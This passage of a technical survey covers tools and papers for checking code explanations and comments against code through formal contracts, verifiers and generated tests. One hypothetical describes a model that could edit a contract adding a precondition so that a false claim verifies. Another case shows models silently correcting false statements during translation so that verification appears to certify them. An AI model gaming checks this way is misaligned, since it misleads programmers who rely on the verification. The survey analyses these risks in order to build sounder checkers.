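Mathematicians have the same problem when they use AI to translate written proofs into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to turn a faulty argument for a true theorem into a Lean proof that compiles. The theorem states that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. The model found the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a proof that Lean accepts. Someone who checked only that Lean accepted the proof would conclude that the original argument was fine.

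The request partly explains the result, because no faithful translation of the faulty argument could have compiled. But a tool that keeps asking a model for contracts until one passes the verifier also favors unfaithful translations when the explanation is wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues also compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with the Lean proof that accompanies it. One bound in the paper requires four more derivatives of the input than of the output, whereas the closest Lean results require five. The Lean proof establishes the main theorem but not that bound as printed. Bastounis and colleagues say that Lean hasn't checked the written argument, but they don't say the argument is wrong.

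They also argue that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a problem no algorithm can solve. This claim concerns arbitrary text, so it doesn't rule out a reliable translation of a simple statement such as "it subtracts the amount".

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often translations go wrong, using 227 university-level mathematical statements. One system's Lean compiled for 87.2% of them, but two judging models accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Newer models do much better, though the judge still rejected about one in six of their translations. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83% of the translations by each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own single attempts.

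### How Monty chooses a contract

For Java, the most careful attempt is Monty, a tool that Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, built to translate English assertions about methods into a version of JML. Some earlier tools generated several formulas and dropped those that the code failed. That is reasonable if the sentence is known to be true, but it would ruin a check on an explanation. Given "the balance always stays positive", such a filter would delete `balance > 0` and keep `balance >= 0`. Monty instead keeps candidates of both kinds until the end:

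1. A language model receives the method signatures, their documentation and the sentence, and writes five candidate formulas. These can refer to the method's inputs and result, and to public methods that report on an object without changing it, such as `size()`.
2. Monty compiles each candidate and runs the method on many automatically generated inputs, a technique known as fuzzing. It records whether the formula crashes, turns out false on some run, or holds on all of them.
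3. A model translates the formula back into English. Another prompt compares this description with the original sentence, clause by clause and in both directions, and asks for a score between −1 (contradiction) and 1 (full agreement). Monty averages eight such scores and drops any candidate below 0.6.
4. Monty keeps the best-scoring candidate that passed the fuzz tests and the best-scoring one that failed them. It looks for a concrete case on which the two differ and asks the user whether the intended assertion holds there.

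None of these steps is a proof. Fuzzing can miss a failing input, and the score in step 3 is a model's judgement.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the process with `ArrayList.add(index, element)`, which inserts an element into a Java list and shifts the later ones to the right. The sentence says that, if the index is valid, the inserted element will be at that index afterwards. One candidate amounts to this, where `==>` means "implies":

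```java
(0 <= index && index <= \old(size())) ==> get(index).equals(element)
```

It looks right but fails if someone inserts `null`, which stands for the absence of an object. Java lists can contain `null`, so `get(index)` then returns `null`, and calling `equals` on that throws an exception. This is candidate 1 in the table.

| Candidate | Feature | Result of the checks | Conformance score |
|---|---|---|---|
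| 0 | treats two nulls as equal | passes | 1.000 |
| 1 | calls `equals` on a possible null | crashes | 1.000 |
| 2 | differs from the reference formula | false on some input | 0.875 |
| 3 | requires the index to be less than the old size | false on some input | 0.525 |
| 4 | has an extra parenthesis | does not compile | 1.000 |

Back-translation cannot reveal a difference between two formulas if ordinary English describes both in the same way. Candidate 1 scores as well as candidate 0 because its English description, that the element at the index "equals the inserted element", fits both formulas.

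Candidate 3 excludes insertion at the very end of the list, where the index equals the old size. The judge noticed this, and the score fell below the threshold. Fuzzing could not have caught that particular mistake, since narrowing the condition never makes a true statement false. (The candidate failed its fuzz test as well, so it presumably had some other fault.)

That leaves candidates 0 and 1, which differ when `null` is inserted. Monty queries the user about this case and selects candidate 0. In the experiments, however, a program rather than a person answered such queries by evaluating the reference formula on the case, so the simulated user's answers always matched the sentence's intended meaning.

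### Results on 541 tasks

The tasks cover 22 Java classes, and each task pairs an English sentence with a reference formula. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the sentences from the formulas, but a team member wrote 39 by hand. In the table, "first answer" is the share of tasks where the model's first candidate matched the reference, and "accuracy" is the same share for Monty's final choice. Precision counts only the tasks where Monty returned a formula it rated highly enough. Recall counts only the tasks where at least one of the five candidates was right.

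| Tasks | Model | First answer | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main set (416) | GPT-oss | 85.3% | 89.7% | 92.8% | 97.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder | 75.0% | 75.7% | 91.6% | 93.2% |
| Handwritten sentences (39) | GPT-oss | 74.4% | 84.6% | 86.8% | 97.1% |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.1% | 59.0% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Faulty code (20) | GPT-oss | 60.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 93.3% |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder | 60.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% | 92.3% |
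| False assertions (66) | GPT-oss | 54.5% | 57.6% | 61.3% | 82.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder | 16.7% | 7.6% | 22.7% | 26.3% |

A "match" means that a test generator found no values on which the two formulas differed, so even the scoring relies on tests.

Over all 541 tasks, Monty raises GPT-oss's accuracy from 79.9% for its first answers to 84.7%, with a precision of 88% and a recall of 96%. Qwen2.5-Coder, the smaller model, gets slightly fewer tasks right with Monty (65.6%) than without it (66.5%), but its precision rises to 87% because Monty gives no answer about a quarter of the time. This is a good trade-off for checking explanations, because leaving a sentence unchecked does less harm than wrongly certifying it. The questions to the user contributed little. With GPT-oss, Monty produced a question and one of the two candidates was right in only 15 tasks.

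### When the sentence is false

The last two rows of the table matter most for explanations. They cover 66 tasks, which the team made by changing correct formulas into incorrect or misleading ones and having Claude describe them in English. A faithful translation of such a description should be false of the code. With GPT-oss, Monty returned a correct translation in 38 tasks, compared with 36 for the model's first answers. With Qwen2.5-Coder, Monty returned 22 formulas, of which 5 were correct, while the model's first answers were correct in 11 tasks. In 47 of the 66 tasks, none of Qwen's five candidates was correct.

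Liu and colleagues suspect that language models are biased toward assertions that look valid. For example, a false explanation might say that `add` replaces the element at the given index, an easy mistake because the list method `set` does that. The explanation implies `size() == \old(size())`, which a single test can refute. But a model that has learned how Java lists behave might instead write that the size grows by one, and the verifier would prove it. The reader would then see the false explanation presented as proved, because the model had corrected the error in translation.

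The accuracy figures don't show how often this happens. Some of the wrong formulas may have been false in a different way from the original sentence, so a verifier would still reject the sentence, but for the wrong reason. A better measure would be the share of false sentences whose translations pass, which the paper doesn't report.

The clause-by-clause comparison should catch some repairs, but the judge's instructions conflict. The prompt lists flipped inequalities and excluded endpoints among the things to look for, yet it also includes instructions to "ignore fine-grained details" and to allow small additions such as the handling of edge cases. False explanations often differ from true ones in such details. The score is also a weak signal overall. Across all the candidates that GPT-oss generated, a correct one outscored an incorrect one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.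 With a judge that read the formula directly, without back-translation, the rate was 62%.

Stronger models translate true sentences better. On 96 tasks from the main set, GPT-5.5 got 88.5% right on the first answer and Claude Opus 4.8 got 90.6%. But all of those assertions were true, so the results don't show whether these models also repair false ones less often. The polynomial example is a reason to doubt that they do, since it took a capable model to find the correct argument near the faulty one.

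### Withholding the code and keeping the preconditions

A translator that can't see the code has less opportunity to correct a wrong sentence to match it. *Beyond Postconditions* withholds the code and calls the task of writing contracts this way NL2Contract. Its main result concerns the opposite mistake, in which the translation makes a true description look false.

One of its examples is a function that returns the largest prime factor of n. The documentation assumes that n is greater than 1 and not prime. An earlier prompt, which asked only for a postcondition, produced one that left out this assumption. The verifier CrossHair then reported a bug at n = 1, although the function is correct for every input it is meant to handle.

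Asking for preconditions as well made a large difference. In the experiment, a contract was sound if it permitted only inputs that the function is meant to handle and a correct implementation met the postcondition on all of them. With one attempt per problem, three models produced sound contracts 66.7% to 81.1% of the time, compared with 11.5% to 13.4% when they wrote postconditions alone. Ordinary tests had hidden the problem, because 59.1% to 86.6% of the postconditions written alone passed them. The soundness verdicts are stronger than test results but are not always proofs, because a contract counted as sound if CrossHair found no violation within 60 seconds.

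The same experiment offers some evidence that a translation can preserve a disagreement between prose and code. Given the documentation of 31 faulty Python functions, the models wrote contracts that let CrossHair find 14 of the bugs. Even with human-written reference contracts, it could confirm only 19. With postconditions alone, it found between 3 and 5. The documentation was right in these cases, but a false explanation of correct code would produce the same kind of conflict.

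Preconditions can also hide errors. If a model translated "it refuses withdrawals larger than the balance" into a contract with the precondition `amount <= balance`, the contract would exclude every case the sentence describes. A checker therefore has to compare the conditions in the contract with those in the sentence, as well as the promised results.

### Back-translation by a model that has not seen the sentence

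The tool claimcheck, by Fernanda Graciolli and Nada Amin, only compares a formal statement that someone has already written with the English requirement they claim it covers. The formal statements are lemmas, or proved propositions, in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Graciolli explained in *New open tool* (2026) that Amin built claimcheck for a hackathon that February, to help check that a proof guarantees what people wanted it to guarantee.

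By default, one model (Claude Haiku) translates the lemma into English without seeing the requirement, because a model that knows what a lemma is supposed to mean may read that meaning into it. A second model (Claude Sonnet) then compares the translation with the requirement and either confirms or disputes the match. For example, the requirement might be that a counter never goes below zero, and the lemma might be that any state satisfying the counter's invariant has `m >= 0`.

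The developers tested three set-ups on 36 pairs of requirements and lemmas. Eight of the lemmas were deliberately bogus, being trivially true, too weak or too narrow. The tool's README, on Socket's *claimcheck* page, gives these results:

| Set-up | Correct verdicts | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, the first working blind | 96.3% (104 of 108) | 3 |
| One prompt that translates, then compares | 86.1% (31 of 36) | 1 |
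| The same prompt through Claude Code, a coding agent | 69.4% (25 of 36) | 1 |

A program that confirmed every pair would score 77.8%, so the Claude Code set-up did worse than no check at all, and the single prompt did only slightly better. According to the README, the blind step prevents bias. That may well be right, but the set-ups also differed in their models and in whether they handled the pairs together or one at a time. The three runs used the same 36 pairs, so they show that the result is fairly stable but add no new cases. It would also help to know how many bogus lemmas each set-up caught, because four errors in 108 verdicts would look much worse if all four were among the 24 verdicts on bogus lemmas.

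A follow-up tool comes closer to checking explanations. It compares a programmer's plain-English description of a function with the `requires` and `ensures` clauses beside it, and reports a "gap" if the description has no clauses to back it. The example on Socket's *lemmascript-claimcheck* page is a function `clamp`, whose description says that it clamps x into the range from lo to hi. The formal part is:

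```java
//@ requires lo <= hi
//@ ensures \result >= lo && \result <= hi
```

The README presents `clamp` as its example of a faithful description, but these clauses omit part of that description. They require the result to stay in range but don't require it to equal `x` when `x` is already in range, so a function that always returned `lo` would satisfy them. Both people and models can easily miss this omission.

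### Clover's six checks

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) uses exact tools for more of the work. It starts with a function's code, its contract and its docstring (a short description in English), and checks every pair in both directions. Dafny checks directly that the code meets the contract. For the other five checks, GPT-4 reconstructs one item from another, and Clover compares the reconstruction with the original.

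| Starting from | Reconstructed item | What decides whether it matches |
|---|---|---|
| code and contract | none | a Dafny proof that the code meets the contract |
| docstring | contract | a Dafny proof that the two contracts are equivalent |
| contract | code | the outputs on five test inputs |
| docstring | code | the outputs on five test inputs |
| contract | docstring | GPT-4's judgement |
| code | docstring | GPT-4's judgement |

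In one example, the docstring describes a function that returns the largest number in an array. The original contract requires the array's length to be at least 1, and GPT-4's version requires it to be greater than 0. Dafny proves that the two contracts are equivalent, so the difference in wording doesn't matter. Rebuilding the code from the contract also tests how completely the contract specifies the code's behavior.

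On 60 textbook programs, Clover accepted 45 of the correct versions (75%) with one attempt at each check, and 52 (87%) when any one of ten attempts could pass. It accepted none of 240 incorrect versions. Sixty of these differed from the correct versions only in the docstring, so they are the closest match to a false explanation of correct code. With a single attempt, translating the docstring into a contract and using Dafny to compare it with the original contract caught 57 of them. Translating the contract into a docstring and asking GPT-4 to compare it with the original docstring caught 42. With ten attempts, the figures fell to 54 and 34, because each extra attempt gave a wrong docstring another chance to pass. Sun and colleagues note that GPT-4 tended to accept docstrings that omitted or added information.

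Clover also found errors that nobody had planted. In an existing collection of 50 Dafny programs, 33 were simple and precise enough for it to handle. It accepted 24, all of them correct, and rejected nine. Six of those nine were faulty, and in five the docstring contradicted the precondition.

These are good results, but they come from short, single-method programs and an old model. A newer model would probably make fewer of the Dafny syntax errors that caused most of the failed reconstructions, so the acceptance rate should be higher today. The perfect record on incorrect programs is harder to extrapolate. Clover also requires each docstring to determine a unique output for every input. The sentence "the balance never goes negative" doesn't do that, so code rebuilt from it could do almost anything. The method suits a complete description better than the separate sentences of an explanation.

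### Round trips without an existing contract

Clark Barrett, one of Clover's developers, later worked on a method that needs only the English sentence. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) have a model turn a sentence into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. An SMT solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a model identifies the step that went wrong and tries to repair it. They tested the method on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

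The solver compares the formulas exactly, but it never checks them against the original sentence. Suppose the first step turns "the balance always stays positive" into `balance >= 0`, which wrongly allows zero. The second step might turn that formula into "the balance is never negative", and the third would give `balance >= 0` again. The solver would report that the formulas are equivalent, because later steps that are faithful preserve a mistake made in the first. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this and treat agreement between the formulas as necessary but not sufficient.

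A solver can compare two formulas, but comparing a formula with an English sentence takes a person or a model. The team therefore had a separate language model compare each original rule with its back-translation, to test whether the round-trip check was related to how well the rule's meaning was preserved. Rules that failed the solver's check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed. Passing is some evidence of a faithful translation, perhaps because a model is less likely to translate an unclear rule the same way twice. It is weaker evidence when a model misreads a rule the same way every time.

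## Checking the claims against the code by proof or by test

Once a sentence has a faithful contract, a tool can check that contract against the code. Take "it refuses withdrawals larger than the balance", and suppose that "refuses" means leaving the balance alone. The checker has to drop the precondition `amount <= balance`, which excludes every case the sentence describes and would make it trivially provable. The sentence then becomes a postcondition that the code can fail:

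```java
/*@ requires 0 < amount;
  @ ensures amount > \old(balance) ==> balance == \old(balance);
  @*/
```

Substituting `balance - amount` for the final balance, as in the earlier proof, gives this verification condition:

(0 < amount ∧ balance ≥ 0 ∧ balance = b₀) → (amount > b₀ → balance − amount = b₀)

A balance of 10 and an amount of 15 satisfy all the assumptions, but the conclusion then requires −5 to equal 10, so the sentence is false. Any other oversized withdrawal would also refute it, since the final equation holds only when the amount is zero. The same input refutes the exception reading, because `withdraw` returns normally.

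`withdraw` itself isn't faulty, because its contract makes the caller responsible for preventing overdrafts. A correct explanation would be "the caller must not request more than the balance". A reader could easily confuse this with the false explanation, because both mention the same condition and suggest that overdrafts don't happen. But a programmer who believes the false one will leave the check out of `payRent()`, and a rent of 500 will take an account holding 300 down to −200.

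Without the precondition, the balance can fall to −5, which also breaks the class invariant. A tool that reported only whether the whole contract passed would therefore reject the true claim "it subtracts the amount" as well. The tool needs to report a separate result for the clause that each claim describes.

### Proved, refuted and undecided

A sentence is proved if the verifier shows that its contract holds for every permitted input. It is refuted if somebody finds a permitted input on which the code breaks the contract. Otherwise it is undecided, as many true sentences are.

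*Next Steps in LLM-Supported Java Verification*, by Samuel Teuber and Bernhard Beckert, gives a small example. A method `f(x)` returns `g(-x)`, and `g` doubles its argument, so `f` returns −2x. A verifier that checks one method at a time uses only the contract of `g`, not its code, when it checks `f`. If `g` has no contract, the proof that `f` returns −2x fails, even though the claim is true and easy for a person to check.

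Such a verifier might produce a misleading counterexample. Since it has no information about `g`, it has to allow for `g(-3)` returning 7, in which case `f(3)` would return 7 instead of the correct value, −6. Running `f(3)` does return −6. A checker should therefore run the code on any counterexample before reporting that a sentence is false.

A proof can also fail because the solver runs out of time. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification*, Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2026) had language models annotate C programs in ACSL, a contract notation for C, and tried the results with four solvers. On the annotations by GPT-5.2, the solver Alt-Ergo timed out 272 times and CVC4 8 times, over almost the same number of runs. Timeouts like these depend more on the solver than on the code, so it makes sense to try several solvers before calling a sentence undecided.

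### Letting a model supply the missing annotations

Loops cause the same kind of trouble as calls. Suppose someone rewrote the body of `withdraw` to take off one unit at a time:

```java
int left = amount;
while (left > 0) {
  balance = balance - 1;
  left = left - 1;
}
```

This still subtracts the amount, but KeY needs a loop invariant to prove it. One that works is

left ≥ 0 ∧ balance − left = b₀ − amount.

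Both variables fall by one on each pass, so their difference stays the same. When the loop ends, `left` is 0, so the balance is b₀ − amount.

Teuber and Beckert use a language model to write such annotations and KeY to check them. Each Java file is missing either a loop invariant or a contract for a called method. After a syntax error, the model gets the parser's message. After a failed proof, it gets the labels of the proof's unfinished parts, such as "Invariant Initially Valid".

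With up to 50 attempts per task, GPT-4o filled 24 of 27 gaps for loop invariants but only 8 of 14 for called methods. KeY's feedback contributed little, since the model still filled 23 and 7 when it started afresh each time without feedback. Teuber and Beckert suspect that the model sometimes got stuck on a wrong answer and kept making small changes to it. The samples are small, and the success rates are probably out of date because GPT-4o is an old model.

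The method is safe for checking explanations as long as the model cannot edit the contract that represents the sentence. A bad loop invariant cannot make a false sentence pass, because KeY has to prove the invariant too. But if the model could add `requires amount <= balance` to the contract, it could make the "refuses" sentence pass on the next attempt.

Library calls are harder to check when the library's source code is unavailable. Someone then has to assume a contract for the call, and the proof depends on that assumption. For example, if `withdraw` called a logging library, the proof that "it changes nothing else" would hold only if the library doesn't change the account.

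### Tests, and how often the prose is wrong

A test avoids these difficulties by running the code, including its loops and library calls. To test the "refuses" sentence, a program can create an account with a balance of 10, withdraw 15, and check that the balance is still 10. The balance is actually −5, which refutes the sentence. But as with any runtime check, a passing test shows only that the claim holds for the inputs tried.

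How much checking is worthwhile depends on how often explanations are wrong. Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, examined 540 comments that three models wrote for 180 Java methods. They found demonstrably inaccurate statements in at least half of the comments by StarCoder, a third of those by GPT-3 and about a fifth of those by GPT-4. According to one comment, the method would throw an exception when a parameter was not positive, but the code returned "not a number" instead.

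That is now a historical figure, although *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, still relies on it. Newer rates vary widely, partly because they count different things:

- *RubberDuckBench* (2026) asked models 15 questions about code. On average, 58.3% of a model's answers contained a hallucination, meaning invented information about the project or a library. The best model, Grok 4, had them in 6 of 15.
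- *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026) had a model derive requirements from existing software. Human reviewers found that the code did not implement 7 of the 114 requirements that the model had marked as implemented, or 6.1%.

These rates are closer than they look. If 6.1% of claims are false and the errors are independent, an explanation with ten claims has a 47% chance of containing at least one false claim. A rate per claim is therefore more useful than a rate per explanation, and a checker should work claim by claim.

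Faulty code produces a different kind of error. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), a Gemini model wrote descriptions of 318 faulty methods. Only 48 preserved the bug, while 198 gave the correct behavior needed to fix it. The prompt was designed to get the correct behavior, to help the model write better tests. As explanations of the code, however, those 198 descriptions were wrong about the behavior that a person looking for the bug would need to know.

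Tests cannot catch every error. In *ReFEree*, Bae, Na and colleagues (2026) sorted the mistakes in 300 summaries written by three older models. About 35% of the mistakes misdescribed what the code does, which a test or a proof could reveal. Another 29% were wrong types or names, many of which ordinary programming tools can check. But 33% were irrelevant or unsupported additions, such as a purpose that nobody could confirm from the code.

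### Testing a comment

A model can check documentation by turning it into tests and running them, a method Kang and colleagues call document testing. *Vibe Coding* is therefore too pessimistic in arguing that documentation lacks the verification loop that generated tests have because a model cannot execute a document.

They had first run nine existing detectors on 141 of the GPT-3 comments, including tools built to find mismatches between code and comments, measures of textual similarity, and a prompt that asked the model whether the comment was accurate. None of the scores had a statistically significant relationship with accuracy. A sample of 141 could be too small to reveal a weak relationship, and model judges have since done better. On Python summaries, Bae and colleagues report average correlations with human ratings of about 0.4 for several model judges. Their own judge, which also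 looks up the code that a function depends on, reached 0.46, while measures of word overlap had correlations near zero. But ChatGPT had planted at least one error in every summary in that study, and planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

Document testing has three steps:

1. A model reads the comment and the method's signature, but not its body, and lists testable properties in the form "when this condition holds, the method does that".
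2. The model writes three tests for each property, with the class's constructors and some existing tests as a guide.
3. The tests run on the real code, and the passes and failures determine the comment's score.

The score comes from Bayes' rule. Let p₁ be the chance that a test written from an accurate comment passes, and p₂ the lower chance for an inaccurate comment. If the tests are independent, each pass multiplies the odds that the comment is accurate by p₁/p₂, and each failure multiplies them by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂). Taking logarithms and rescaling gives

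score = passes − w × failures, where w = log((1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁)) / log(p₁/p₂).

(The paper prints this fraction upside down.) If p₁ were 0.8 and p₂ were 0.6, w would be about 2.4, so one failure would outweigh two passes. In the experiments, the score worked best with w above 10, so passes did little more than break ties. This is reasonable because one false statement makes a comment inaccurate, however many true statements it also contains.

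According to one comment, a table lookup would return `null` for an unknown column. The test checked for `null` and the lookup threw an exception, so the failure pinpointed the false sentence in the comment. But overall the score was a weak filter. At one threshold it removed 46% of the inaccurate comments and kept 72% of the accurate ones. If a third of the comments were inaccurate before filtering, about 27% of the remaining ones would still be inaccurate.

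### A second check on the tests

A test can fail because the comment is wrong or because the model misread the comment when it wrote the test. Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish these cases in *CASCADE*. Their tool also writes tests from the documentation, but if any test fails, a model writes a new version of the method from the same documentation without seeing the original body. The tool then runs the tests on both versions.

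| Existing code | Code written from the documentation | What CASCADE concludes |
|---|---|---|
| fails | passes | evidence of a mismatch |
| fails | fails | the test is probably wrong, so ignore it |
| passes | passes | no evidence of a mismatch |
| passes | fails | the new code is unreliable, so report nothing for this method |

CASCADE reports a mismatch only if at least one test falls in the first row and none falls in the last. For example, the documentation of `startsWithAny`, a method in a widely used Java library, described matching as case-insensitive. A test that looked for "hell" at the start of "HELLO World!" failed on the real code and passed on the new code. The documentation was wrong, probably because somebody copied it from a neighboring method. When Kiecker and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini directly whether the code and documentation disagreed, it usually answered no. The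 comparison takes place in another method, which the test runs but whose behavior the model could only guess.

To evaluate CASCADE, the team searched 4,474 commits by hand for cases where developers had corrected false documentation. This produced 71 inconsistent pairs of code and documentation that they could still run, along with 814 consistent ones. On a balanced set of 71 inconsistent and 71 consistent pairs, CASCADE found 15 of the mismatches and raised 2 false alarms, for a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.21.

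The second check reduces both the number of mismatches found and the number of false alarms. Without it, CASCADE found 41 mismatches but raised 27 false alarms. Someone maintaining a large library may prefer the stricter version, which includes the check. For a reader about to rely on an explanation, avoiding 25 false alarms is much less clearly worth missing 26 more errors.

The team also ran versions of CASCADE on current Java, C# and Rust projects and reported 13 new mismatches, 10 of which developers have since fixed. Sometimes the code was at fault, as with a C# method that was documented as returning random numbers across a whole range but crashed near the top of it. In the nine projects where the tool found something, it raised 44 false alarms and found 30 real mismatches, 17 of which were too minor to report. These runs mostly used an older model, GPT-4o-mini.

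### Comparing false alarms

*METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025) works in the opposite direction. EvoSuite generates tests that record what the code does, and GPT-3.5 judges whether each recorded result agrees with the documentation. In one example, a faulty method returns "ine" as the package name for "line.separator", where the documentation implies "line". METAMON also prompts GPT-3.5 with the negated test, repeats both prompts five times, and combines the answers into a score.

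This avoids the risk of expecting the wrong output, because the recorded output is what the code produced. But the tests aren't designed to check any particular sentence, and EvoSuite might never generate one that withdraws more than the balance. METAMON also lets the model answer "undecidable", and its scores tracked the real mismatches better with that option.

*DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2026) checks documentation against code without running the code. With ordinary prompts, Llama 3.1 flagged over 90% of functions as inconsistent with their documentation, often because the documentation left out some detail. DocPrism has the model sort the reported inconsistencies into documented behavior that the code doesn't provide, direct contradictions, and omissions, and then discards the omissions. This cut the share of flagged functions to 17%. The same filter would suit explanations,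 which can leave things out without being false.

| Tool | Pairs tested | Precision | Recall | Consistent pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASCADE | real mismatches and their corrections, half and half | 0.88 | 0.21 | 4% |
| METAMON, usual threshold | planted faults and correct code, half and half | 0.72 | 0.48 | about 18% |
| METAMON, stricter threshold | the same | 0.93 | 0.20 | about 2% |
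| DocPrism | 1,991 functions as developers left them | 0.63 | not measured | about 7% |

The last column is best for comparing the tools, because precision falls when mismatches are rare. CASCADE's precision dropped to 0.39 when only a tenth of the pairs were inconsistent. DocPrism reached 0.63 on ordinary code, where its developers confirmed mismatches in 11% of functions, so it may well be the better tool in practice. In the last column, CASCADE's 4% covers all 814 consistent pairs, and the other figures follow from the published rates.

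The data differ too much to be sure. Kiecker and colleagues assumed that most of their consistent pairs were consistent on the grounds that nobody had corrected them, so some of CASCADE's "false alarms" may have been right. METAMON's results depend on planted faults, and artificial data can mislead. Xu and colleagues report that C4RLLaMA, an older detector, had a precision of 0.83 on artificially paired code and documentation but 0.08 on real Java functions.

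All three tools mainly target documentation written by people. If CASCADE's rates carried over to 1,000 model-written comments, 200 of them false, it would flag about 42 of the false ones and 30 of the true ones, so a flagged comment would be more likely false than true. But 158 false comments would remain among the 928 it didn't flag, an error rate of 17%, barely below the original 20%. A tool that shows such results to readers should therefore mark an unflagged sentence as undecided rather than correct.

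## Measuring how much a verified contract says

A proof covers every permitted input, which seems to avoid the weakness of tests. But the contract determines which inputs are permitted and which results count as violations, so a bad contract can make the proof worthless. Leaving the class invariant aside, `withdraw` meets both of these contracts:

```java
//@ ensures true;
```

```java
/*@ requires amount > 0 && amount < 0;
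  @ ensures balance == 1000000;
  @*/
```

No result can violate the first contract. The second requires a final balance of a million, but only when the amount is both positive and negative. No such amount exists, so no input could expose the error. The verification condition holds because its assumptions are false for every input, and a false assumption implies anything.

These are vacuous contracts, which pass the verifier but rule out little or no behavior. A tool can detect the extreme cases by trying to prove that the precondition is always false or the postcondition always true. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran this check on 7,081 contracts that language models had written and that Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, had accepted. Only 104 (1.5%) were vacuous in this strict sense.

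More often, a contract rules out something, but not enough. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a function returns a shortest list from a collection. The generated contract requires the result to have the minimum length but doesn't require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the contract would accept [9] as the result.

### Too strong and too weak at once

A single contract can have opposite faults in its two halves. The method `changeCase` swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote this contract for it, and OpenJML verified it:

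```java
/*@ requires c >= 'A' && c <= 'z';
  @ ensures (c >= 'a' && c <= 'z')
  @           ==> (\result >= 'A' && \result <= 'Z');
  @*/
public char changeCase(char c)
```

| Input | Actual result | Results the contract allows |
|---|---|---|
| `b` | `B` | any capital letter |
| `B` | `b` | any character |
| `+` | `+` | any character, because the precondition excludes this input |

The postcondition is too weak because it covers only lowercase input, and even then it doesn't specify which capital letter the method returns. The precondition is too strong because it rules out `+`, which the method handles correctly. Repairing the contract means strengthening the `ensures` clause and weakening the `requires` clause. The verifier accepts the contract without flagging either problem.

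### Four scores

The example comes from *Spec-Harness*, in which Md Rakib Hossain Misu and colleagues present a tool of the same name that scores the two halves separately. It works in three steps:

1. It runs the method on many generated inputs. An input on which the method returns normally is valid, and its output gives a correct pair (i, o). An input that causes an exception or a timeout is invalid.
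2. It alters each correct output into as many as five wrong ones, called mutants. For an integer o, these are values such as o + 1, o + 2, o − 1, o − 2 and 0.
3. It replaces the method's body with a stub that fixes one input and one output, then asks OpenJML to prove that the contract accepts them and, separately, that it rejects them. If neither proof succeeds within 300 seconds, the tool leaves that check out of the score.

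The third step avoids treating a failed proof as a refutation. With Pre for the precondition, Post for the postcondition and o′ for a mutated output, the scores are:

| Score | Formula | What a low score indicates |
|---|---|---|
| PostCorr | share of correct pairs (i, o) with Pre(i) → Post(i, o) | a wrong postcondition |
| PostComp | share of mutated pairs (i, o′) with Pre(i) ∧ ¬Post(i, o′) | a weak postcondition |
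| PreCorr | share of valid inputs i with Pre(i) | a precondition that is too strong |
| PreComp | share of invalid inputs i with ¬Pre(i) | a precondition that is too weak |

"Corr" is short for correctness and "Comp" for completeness. Lahiri calls a contract "sound" if it accepts correct behavior and "complete" if it rejects incorrect behavior, while Wang and colleagues use the two words the other way round.

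### The postcondition scores by hand

Take a method that returns the larger of two integers, with this contract:

```java
//@ ensures \result >= a && \result >= b;
```

Suppose there are three tests.

| Inputs | Correct output | Mutants | Mutants the contract rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7 | 7 | 8, 9, 6, 5, 0 | 6, 5, 0 |
| 4, 4 | 4 | 5, 6, 3, 2, 0 | 3, 2, 0 |
| 10, −5 | 10 | 11, 12, 9, 8, 0 | 9, 8, 0 |

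The contract accepts all three correct outputs, so PostCorr is 3/3 = 1. It rejects 9 of the 15 mutants, so PostComp is 9/15 = 0.6. The six it accepts are all too large, which suggests that the contract is missing an upper bound on the output.

Adding `requires b >= 0` would exclude the third test. PostCorr would stay at 1, because an implication with a false condition is true, but PostComp would fall to 6/15 = 0.4 and PreCorr to 2/3. The formulas therefore penalize a contract whose precondition excludes inputs the method handles. PreComp isn't defined here because the method never fails.

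Replacing the postcondition with `\result == a || \result == b` gives perfect scores on both measures, because the new postcondition accepts every correct output and rejects all 15 mutants. But a method that returned the smaller number would also satisfy it. None of the mutants is the other input, although programmers can easily return the wrong one of two numbers. Lahiri makes the general point that mutated outputs should resemble natural mistakes, which small changes to a number often don't.

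### What 14,936 verified contracts contained

Misu and colleagues collected contracts for the 120 Java methods in SpecGenBench and 662 from a larger set, FormalBench. Six language models wrote most of the contracts, using 11 prompts from three earlier projects. Two older tools, Daikon and Houdini, supplied the rest. OpenJML verified 14,936 contracts in total.

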